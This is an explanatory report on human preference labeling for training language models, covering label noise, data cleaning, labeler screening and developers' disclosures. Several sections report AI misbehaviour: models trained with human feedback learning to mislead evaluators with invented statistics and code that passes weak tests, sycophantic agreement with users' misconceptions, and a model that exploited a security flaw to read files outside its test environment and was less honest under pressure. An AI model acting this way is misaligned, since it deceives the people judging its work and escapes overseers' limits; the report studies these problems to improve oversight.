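The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer higher, regardless of the margin. Suppose 95% of labelers prefer one answer, so that a well-trained reward model scores it log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 points, above the other. Reversing 30% of the labels at random would cut the answer's share to 68% and its lead to 0.75 points. Accuracy on this pair wouldn't change, because the better answer would still rank first, but reinforcement learning would give the model a weaker incentive to produce it. A developer could optimize harder to compensate, but that would also magnify any mistakes in the scores.

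In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four public datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, while their confidence drifted toward 50%. The researchers call the datasets extremely tolerant of noise, but these percentages overstate the tolerance because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For example, a reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it is right about 55% of the time, so it has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

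In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's data, trained reward models of two sizes, and measured accuracy and the average lead separately. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average lead halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu then used the smaller reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, and judged their choices with a model trained on the original labels. The choices got worse as more labels were reversed, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. Yet every reward model scored its own choices higher when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

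The harm depended heavily on which pairs were mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the easiest 30% left most of it intact. Real mistakes tend to fall on hard pairs, so experiments that spread errors evenly may understate the harm. However, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same error rate, so this question isn't settled.

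That 2024 work measured how well trained language models performed on summarization and dialogue. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when they were completely random.

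The effect of label errors also depends on the type of error and the training method. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, where labels record how strongly someone prefers an answer, shifting labels along that scale had little effect on the reward model. Its average score on the RewardBench test stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Language models trained directly on comparisons seem more sensitive to errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as more labels were reversed, and that DPO and a related method, SimPO, were among the most sensitive. Methods designed to account for label errors lost less accuracy.

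The simple model implies that OpenAI's labelers are wrong 17% of the time, a rate at which noise does moderate damage. If better selection cut that to 10%, agreement between labelers would rise from 72% to 82%. Wu's results suggest that the reward model's accuracy might then improve by less than a percentage point, with a larger gain in its leads. Selection matters more for a developer whose labelers choose almost at random.

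Wu also tested whether people notice when their label is reversed. Fifty people recruited online, all with approval rates of at least 95%, each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. They objected only 9% of the time, and 39 of the 50 never did. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

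Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. Even so, the justifications for swapped answers were about as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. For developers who audit written reasons, a fluent explanation shows that someone engaged with the text, but it is weak evidence that the recorded choice was that person's own.

### Is it better to clean the labels or improve the procedure?

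*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. One of the most successful acts on a pair when most of six public reward models disagree with the human label. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave to answers from a language model trained on each version of the data.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
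|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, even HelpSteer2, whose makers had already excluded about half of their annotations. Reversing the labels helped only on Anthropic's dataset. Some of the other methods did worse than no cleaning. Where the researchers could set how much to remove, 20–30% generally worked best.

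Yeh and Li read 50 of the removed HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. A better labeler could not have fixed these, so the gains don't show that the original labelers were careless. The evaluation may also favor this method, because reward models chose the data and another reward model scored the result. GPT-4o rated the cleaned version better or tied in 65–77% of comparisons, but a 65% rate could mean 35% wins, 30% ties and 35% losses.

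In *RLTHF*, reversing disputed labels improved the language model on both Anthropic's data and Reddit summaries, where the researchers reversed 20% of the labels. Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering their summary data made results worse, but they removed whole groups of labels, while *RLTHF* changed individual labels and kept the dataset the same size.

The best evidence that procedure matters comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The same labelers worked on three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set plus the company's starting data. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of standard tests.

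| What the labelers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full checking procedure and outside tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full procedure required labelers to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI run any code. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be a real improvement. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained by those earlier differences, although practice could account for part of it if the labelers used the full procedure last.

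Because the labelers were the same throughout, selection can't explain the difference. A labeler who passed every entry test would still miss a false date if they had no time to look it up. Skywork did not try the full procedure with weaker labelers, so the experiment doesn't show that selection is unimportant.

### More labels or cleaner labels?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one label each for many comparisons or several labels each for fewer. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested this choice with 12,000 labels on four language tasks, including spotting offensive statements and answering questions about news stories. Labeling 12,000 items once always beat labeling 4,000 items three times and taking the majority label. On offensive statements, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels.

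As a compromise, they labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and used the remaining 2,000 labels for second and third opinions on the 1,000 items that looked most suspicious. The best version scored 81.6 on the same task and matched or slightly beat single labeling overall. None of the four tasks involved comparing model answers.

A rough calculation gives the same ranking for comparisons. If errors are random, the useful signal in n labels with accuracy a is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, or n(2a − 1). Random variation grows only with the square root of n, so the value of the set rises roughly with n(2a − 1)². At 83% accuracy, 12,000 single labels score about 5,300 on this scale. If the same budget buys three labels for each of 4,000 comparisons, the majority votes are right 92% of the time but score only about 2,900.

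OpenAI made the same choice when it gave most summary comparisons to one labeler. Shen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 points. By that estimate, cutting the number of comparisons to a third would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, which the cleaner labels would have had to make up.

However, more data isn't always the better choice. Shen and colleagues found that adding examples improved accuracy on data of the same kind but often didn't improve results on broader tests, and that 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF could outperform 140,000 from Anthropic. Skywork saw no gain from 12 million extra pairs, which had no original human labels, until it filtered them. The prompts and answers may explain both results more than the people who judged them.

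Screening could be much more cost-effective than repeated labeling because it raises accuracy without using up labels. On the same rough scale, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time is worth about 45% more than one from someone who is right 83% of the time. At a dollar per label, 1,000 comparisons by one worker cost $1,000, and the $43 that Zhang and colleagues spent to find each worker would add about 4%. Screening is worth the money only if the test finds more accurate people, and it may not always do so, since the workers Zhang and colleagues selected agreed poorly with experts.

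None of these studies compares models trained on labels from people who passed a screening test with models trained on labels from people who failed it. OpenAI could have run a similar comparison with InstructGPT's unscreened labelers, but used them only for evaluation. In such a trial, people outside the project should assess the models. A second version would give each group the same total budget, including the cost of screening, to find out whether the test was worth the money.

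A small effect of stricter selection on reward model accuracy would be hard to detect. Distinguishing a model with 70% accuracy from one with 70.9% takes about 40,000 test comparisons if their errors are independent, and fewer if they tend to make errors on the same comparisons. Anthropic's public test set has about 8,500. Developers could start with an easier check, comparing labelers' entry test scores with how often experts later agreed with their labels. They would need to hire some people who narrowly failed the test to learn how well those candidates label.

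## Do labelers who pass reward correct answers or agreeable ones?

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published how often experts agreed with the labelers who passed its entry tests, so the best evidence comes from experiments on similar people. In those experiments, people usually choose the correct answer when the other answer's mistake is easy to see. When checking takes time, they often approve a wrong answer that sounds confident and well argued, even when they are attentive, experienced and paid more for being right.

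### What the entry tests measured

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT and Meta's tests for Llama 2 both covered sensitive content, ranking and writing, and Meta also tested language skills. Neither paper describes a separate test of whether candidates would notice a plausible factual error. Some of the ranking questions may have contained one, but Meta's test of judgment allowed four mismatches in 31 questions, so a candidate could have missed every factual error and still passed if there were four or fewer.

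Both companies also scored candidates against answers from their own staff, so neither test could reveal mistakes that the staff shared. Suppose Meta's team believed five common myths and so put five wrong answers in the key. A candidate who believed the same myths could score 31 out of 31, while one who answered every question correctly would match the key on only 26, one short of the pass mark. Having more researchers write the key would help only if most of them knew the correct answers.

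### Three roles for a labeler

How much this matters depends on the labelers' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Labelers can extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They can supply evidence about something outside the company, such as a fact or the public's opinion. Or they can represent the population, which gives their choices authority. The developer can overrule any label it disagrees with when labelers are extending its judgment, but in the other two roles it has a reason to take their answers seriously even when it disagrees.

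| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the developer's labels; agreement between labelers |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between labelers |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither, because real differences of opinion are part of the evidence |
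| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | Neither, because representatives may legitimately disagree |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, though it doesn't fit perfectly. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which treats them as a source of knowledge. It told labelers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. Coyne suspects that such unclear instructions partly explain why labelers so often disagree.

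Coyne classes Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project as one that treats labelers' judgments as evidence, because the company let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and selected them for the sophistication of their conversations. Researchers also discussed hard cases with the labelers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' views into that evidence.

One objection is that a developer may want the truth. OpenAI told its final evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If the researchers meant that, a labeler who looked up a fact and contradicted them was still doing what they wanted. Coyne accepts that the roles can combine in this way, and says such a developer should choose labelers for their ability to find the truth.

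But Coyne also treats any test against the designers' own gold labels as a clear sign of extension, when whether it is one depends on where the labels come from. An answer key based on the researchers' opinions tests how closely a candidate's opinions match theirs, while one copied from a reliable reference work tests knowledge, even if the developer supplies it. Coyne's reading of Anthropic also relies on the company's untested assumption that good writers are good judges.

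Coyne recommends treating labels as evidence on factual questions, such as whether a medication dose is right. Several experiments have measured how good that evidence is.

### Confident answers hide mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people notice. They used hidden instructions to make language models write cautiously or authoritatively, then asked workers on the recruitment site Prolific to mark factual errors. The workers were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings, and the researchers told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

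| Style of answer | Workers marked a factual error in | Researchers marked one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most a little over half of the errors in the cautious answers and about a tenth of those in the authoritative ones.

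Judging by the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the higher error rate in the authoritative answers than in the cautious ones may be due to chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. Still, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Inattention doesn't explain it either. In a related experiment with workers recruited the same way, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal answer with one written for a different prompt, and the workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they had little reason to look things up. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for several kinds of error, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent under three minutes on each pair.

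Factual errors also had little effect on overall ratings. When a separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. Answers that people found more assertive got higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assured.

Labelers seem to judge answers by qualities they can notice quickly, and the harm depends on which qualities those are. In 2019, OpenAI's labelers favored summaries that copied sentences from the source, probably because these were quick to check. This tended to favor accuracy, since a copied sentence is at least faithful to its source. When Llama 2's evaluators chose between two correct answers by style, they didn't reward a false statement. Judging by confidence is riskier, because a model can write a false sentence as confidently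 as a true one.

### Do labelers prefer answers that agree with the user?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether labelers favored agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labelers were also more likely to prefer an answer if it was more truthful.

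The second experiment used 266 misconceptions. A user stated each one, and crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed and one that explained the mistake. The agreeing reply was unusually persuasive because it was the best of 4,096 attempts, as ranked by a reward model. Five people judged each pair, and none could use the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

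The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They chose a false reply because it was convincing. This matters for training because most labelers judge answers to other people's questions.

Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a reward model that had learned partly from human judgments. That model scored replies that agreed with a misconception above short, unexplained corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

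A larger analysis by Meta's researchers suggests labelers are less fond of flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing is often appropriate because many users are right. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

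| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In 40% of the pairs in Anthropic's data, the two answers agreed with the user equally. In the rest, labelers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. Much of that preference was reasonable, because it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid claims about morality or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, people strongly favored agreement even when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Labelers for Meta's Community Alignment dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

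The three datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their labelers, so Meta's training and attention tests may not explain the better result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not broadly teach models to flatter. But they warn that if most users in a dataset are right, labelers who reward agreement for good reasons can still teach a model to favor agreement, and the model may then agree with users who are wrong.

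### Training a model to convince

In Hosking's and Sharma's experiments, researchers asked models for assertive or agreeable answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing without anyone asking for it. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code.

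The 35 evaluators for the reading task came from Upwork, where OpenAI had found some of its labelers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers trained them on examples, used their error rates to verify their skill, and paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
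|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading; reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests of the code | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

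The trained model invented statistics, quoted selectively and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's work as on the original's, but between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task, made more mistakes when judging the trained model. Dismissing the few most easily misled evaluators would therefore not have solved the problem.

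Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and people with more time might have done better. The models were also small, and the reward in the programming task came from an automatic imitation of how people test code, so that result provides little evidence about learning from labels.

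One of the reading task's reward models had learned from people who worked without a time limit, but training a model against it still made wrong answers more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Are experts harder to mislead?

Vendors now sell expert labeling as a remedy for weak judgments, and studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison between experts and other people. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for non-experts, using votes on mathematics problems from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The researchers had two AI models judge which answers were correct and used the 2,143 problems on which the models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, users picked the right one 74% of the time. Their mistakes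 often involved discounts, taxes and square roots, which they could have checked with a calculator. When both answers were right, users still named a winner 56% of the time, often because it was concise or well structured.

Experts choose differently, but it is harder to show that they choose better. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 study, eye doctors compared answers by a medical AI with answers by the doctors who had written the cases, without knowing which was which. Residents preferred the AI's answer 67% of the time, the more experienced fellows 55%, and senior consultants 36%. The consultants may have seen flaws that the residents missed. But the raters as a group scored the AI's answers higher on all five quality criteria, including how suitable the diagnosis and treatment were, so the consultants may instead have preferred a human specialist's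 style.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two people from each group judged every pair of answers. When both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups chose opposite answers 9.2% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other on half of all items, counting ties. Six models ranked the same under either group's labels because the differences mostly canceled out. A reward model might be affected more because it learns from individual labels. In *Search Arena* (2025), a dataset about chatbots that search the web, experts agreed with users on 68% of votes in a small sample, excluding ties. Neither dataset records which answer was correct, so the experts' choices can't be treated as the correct answers.

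Education can also affect which answers people prefer. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment in urban India with two chatbots, one that was more accurate and one whose advice was expected to be more acceptable to people. The accurate chatbot was preferred by 64% of participants with more education and 28% of those with less. Some participants thought advice to rest was too passive and expected a prescription. Requiring labelers to have a degree might therefore increase the share who reward accurate medical advice, but exclude the people who most need that advice in a form they will accept.

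Labelers who claim expertise are not always more accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who did not were right 69.0% of the time. Local students with a background in English scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language. The paper suggests that the recruitment site's description of expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics.

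The most direct test of experts' accuracy is *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. The reports addressed questions the specialists had proposed, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden gold items. The specialists knew that hidden tests would affect their pay, but got only 60.8% of the gold items right.

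Four-fifths of those gold items contained a planted error. If the score depended only on whether specialists correctly judged each claim as supported or unsupported, rejecting every claim would have scored 80%, and the specialists must have accepted between a quarter and a half of the false claims.

Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI systems, though some of the gain may have come from rechecking the same claims. The results have still shifted attention from who does the judging to what help they get. Earlier experiments had suggested that non-experts might be the weak point, but Huang and colleagues found that experts were also unreliable when they worked alone on claims that can take hours to verify. At Skywork, Liu and colleagues found that people working with AI matched carefully checked reference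 labels more often than people labeling without it, especially on factual, mathematical and coding questions.

AI help may also sway people who know less about a subject. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered judgments that an AI judge had disagreed with. Those who knew only a neighboring subject switched to the AI's answer significantly more often than specialists in the subject, who more often treated the difference as a matter of opinion.

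### A polite wrong answer and a blunt right one

A developer could test for these weaknesses with gold items in which the more polite answer is less accurate. For example, a user drafting a museum label might write that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics and ask for a more polished version. One answer praises the draft and returns an elegant label that repeats the mistake. The other begins "That's wrong", explains that one prize was for physics and the other for chemistry, and returns an accurate label. A labeler who wants to help the museum should choose the blunt answer.

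A set of such items needs some care to build:

1. The developer takes each correct answer from a reliable outside source and records the source.
2. It makes the two answers equally long and detailed. The Claude 2 reward model's dislike of short corrections could have been a dislike of missing explanations.
3. It also writes items in which the polite answer is right and the blunt one is wrong. Otherwise labelers could pass by always choosing the ruder answer.
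4. It mixes the items into ordinary work, with the usual time limit and tools.

Huang and colleagues wrote the false versions by altering sentences from real reports to introduce known types of error, then confirmed that each change had made the sentence wrong. This takes much less work than verifying a new claim. They also showed the gold items to the specialists afterward to confirm the answer key.

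The developer should score the two kinds of item separately. A labeler might choose the right answer 95% of the time when it is polite and 60% when it is blunt. The average of 77.5% would pass a 75% cut-off, but the gap shows how strongly tone affects this person's judgment. On the scale that reward models use, accuracy adds 1.67 points to an answer's score for this labeler, and politeness adds 1.27. A reward model trained on such labels would score the blunt correct answer only 0.4 points above the polite wrong one.

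Twenty items whose correct answer is blunt would be enough to find the clearest cases. With a pass mark of 16, a labeler who is right on 60% of such items would have a 5% chance of passing, while one who is right on 90% would have a 96% chance. Adding twenty items whose correct answer is polite would bring the test to 40 items. At five minutes per item, it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost about $50 per person at $15 an hour, or $370 for a specialist at $111 an hour. If each claim took an hour to check, the specialist's cost would rise to $4,440, and most developers would have to use fewer items and accept a less certain result.

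Time limits also affect what a pass means. If labelers have five minutes for each test item but 90 seconds for ordinary work, a good score shows that they can check facts but not that they do so in ordinary work. If everyone fails under the ordinary limit, the developer should change the limit or supply better tools before replacing anyone. For labelers who work with AI help, some test items should include incorrect AI evidence to show who checks it.

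A labeler who prefers the kinder of two correct answers has made no mistake. An answer with a small error may also be the better choice. OpenAI's final instructions for InstructGPT let labelers prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and the stakes were low. A fair gold item therefore needs an error that clearly matters, which leaves out many of the close cases where labelers' judgment is most important.

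Many questions have no settled answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed separate categories for contested claims, religious and value-based claims, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. If a user asks whether to forgive a friend, a gold label would record the developer's opinion, and the test would again measure agreement with the developer. For such questions, a developer can ask labelers to explain their choices and check whether the explanations misstate any facts, without marking the choices right or wrong.

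## What do developers disclose now, and what do they leave out?

Most public information about how leading developers choose and check labelers comes from three papers: OpenAI's on InstructGPT (2022), Anthropic's on its helpful and harmless assistant (2022), and Meta's on Llama 2 (2023). The companies have since released far more capable models and published less about the people who help train them. OpenAI and Anthropic still confirm that they pay people for this work, but their current descriptions don't mention tests, pass marks or error rates.

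### Ten questions about six model families

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) asked the same ten questions about six model families from five companies and searched the public documents on each family for answers. The questions covered the goals of training, who chose them, and which took priority when they conflicted. They also covered how people gave feedback, how the company hired, selected and prepared labelers, and where the prompts came from. The rest covered whether the company filtered the data, how much it collected, how it used the data, and whether it published any.

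The table shows what the survey found on selection and filtering.

| Model family | Hiring, selection and training of labelers | Filtering of their data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT, to GPT-5 | Detailed for InstructGPT; nothing further from GPT-4 on | For InstructGPT, removal of duplicate prompts, very long prompts and personal information |
| Anthropic's Claude, to Claude 4 | Detailed for the 2022 project; later, general statements about "data work platforms" | In 2022, removal of the weakest preferences |
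| Google's Gemini, to 2.5 | Attention to diversity in "certain" projects; nothing on tests or training | Nothing |
| Google's Gemma, to 3 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta's Llama, to Llama 4 | Entry tests for Llama 2; nothing later | Manual review for Llama 2, several cleaning steps for Llama 3, a brief mention of AI classifiers for Llama 4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen, to Qwen 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Chalkidis graded every answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta earned high grades, and only for their early models. Companies were generally more open about what labelers did than about who they were. Alibaba, for example, listed six qualities that labels for Qwen 2.5 should reward, including truthfulness and conciseness, but did not describe the labelers.

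Google reported that its data collection for Gemini met its own best practices for "data enrichment", an industry term that includes labeling. Google based these practices on responsible-sourcing guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. This disclosure doesn't help readers judge the quality of the labels, though it might reassure those worried about working conditions.

Chalkidis worked alone, so the survey has no agreement rate, and some of its readings are open to question. Chalkidis was unsure how OpenAI collected comparisons from its customers for InstructGPT. OpenAI's figures count prompts that customers wrote, and hired labelers ranked the answers. Chalkidis also links Meta's entry tests only to demonstrations, although Meta wrote that it used them to choose people for its various data collection tasks. Neither point affects the main finding. The survey quotes the companies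 at length, so readers can check it.

### What the current documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, is more than 200 pages long, and its section on crowd workers is two sentences long. In that section, Anthropic says it engages people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also promises to work only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces and follow its wellness standards for workers.

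Anthropic appears to reuse this passage from one model to the next. ConductAtlas, a website that records clauses from companies' documents, quotes almost the same words from the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found "no meaningful differences" between the training section of the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and earlier versions.

Like Google's statement about Gemini, the passage covers the treatment of workers and not the accuracy of their labels.

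The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets", filtering and reinforcement learning, but not labelers. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had listed "human trainers" among the sources of data for GPT-5.2, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI GPT-5.2 System Card Update* (2025).

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by EU law, discloses a little more. It states that OpenAI and its vendors "create data" to improve the model on many kinds of tasks, and that OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" on data representing real office work. It doesn't specify the professions, what counted as experience, how many people took part, or whether anyone verified their backgrounds. "Create data" could mean writing demonstrations, comparisons, scoring rubrics or test problems, and each needs different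 checks.

OpenAI adds that its account of the types and quantities of training data also applies to later releases in the model's "lifecycle" but doesn't define the term, so readers can't be sure the account covers GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained this model to follow the conventions of fields such as law, finance and accounting. A law firm deciding whether to rely on the model's memos would have good reason to ask who judged the training examples and what they had to know to be hired.

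### Do disclosure laws cover labelers?

The EU's public form covers public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data, AI-generated data and "other sources". Developers must name any AI models on the market that generated training data, so OpenAI listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The form has no question about the number of labelers, the vendors that hired them or the tests they took. An optional field at the end is for any other information about data processing, and OpenAI entered "N/A".

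OpenAI reports that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. If those interactions include users' choices between two answers, some comparisons come from people nobody screened. The form also doesn't ask developers to separate these comparisons from paid labelers'.

EU regulators can find out more. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and curated their training data, and to provide it on request. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI has, agree to document the methods and resources used to annotate data. They could include a screening test for labelers, but the requirement does not mention screening, and the public doesn't see this documentation.

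California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. For labeled data, the summary must include the types of labels. A developer could probably comply by writing "rankings of model answers" without saying who did the ranking.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers labor in more detail than either law's public summary does. It includes the questions about workers' instructions, pay and protection on which Meta got no points. The average score across all the index's questions fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though the companies and questions also changed. A developer could get full marks on the labor questions without disclosing its labelers' error rate.

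### Do academic researchers report more?

Academic papers often leave out the same facts, so commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation for thin reporting. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long passages of AI-written text. They checked each paper for 20 facts about how the judging was done and gave credit for any information, however vague.

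| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of people judging | 77% |
| Instructions given to them | 52% |
| Agreement between them | 46% |
| Where the researchers recruited them | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Criteria for who could take part | 14% |
| Removal of poor-quality data | 6% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 facts, and none reported all of them. Mei and colleagues would expect about 15 or 16 from most studies, since not every item applies to every design.

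The 14% figure for entry criteria makes academic practice look worse than it is. The researchers looked for such criteria only in papers that named a recruitment platform, and found them in about 40% of those. Some of the other studies used students, invited experts or the papers' own authors, so they had no open pool of applicants to screen. Those studies still needed to show that their labelers judged well.

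OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was unusually open. It gave at least ten of the 20 facts on the same list, including the number of labelers, where OpenAI found them, how it selected them, their instructions and their agreement rate. The main change since then is that OpenAI no longer discloses more than the academic norm. Its omissions also matter more than those in academic papers, because most of the academic judgments only evaluated a finished system, while RLHF judgments shape the model itself.

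Mei and colleagues described their own study in a sample paragraph of about 160 words to show that good reporting needn't take much space. The paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Both sets of figures come from a trial on only five papers. Readers could notice this small slip only because the researchers had published the details.

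### Why developers might stay silent

Developers may withhold some of this information because of competition. Detailed labeling instructions and carefully chosen prompts cost money to develop, and a rival could copy them. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold the results of quality checks. If a rival learned, for example, that 12% of a company's labels had failed an expert's review, it would still have to find and train its own labelers.

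Developers already publish unflattering results, even though these might bring bad publicity. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the underlying model exploited a security flaw to read files outside its test environment, and that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Meta also published its labeler tests and pass marks for Llama 2 less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, despite competition.

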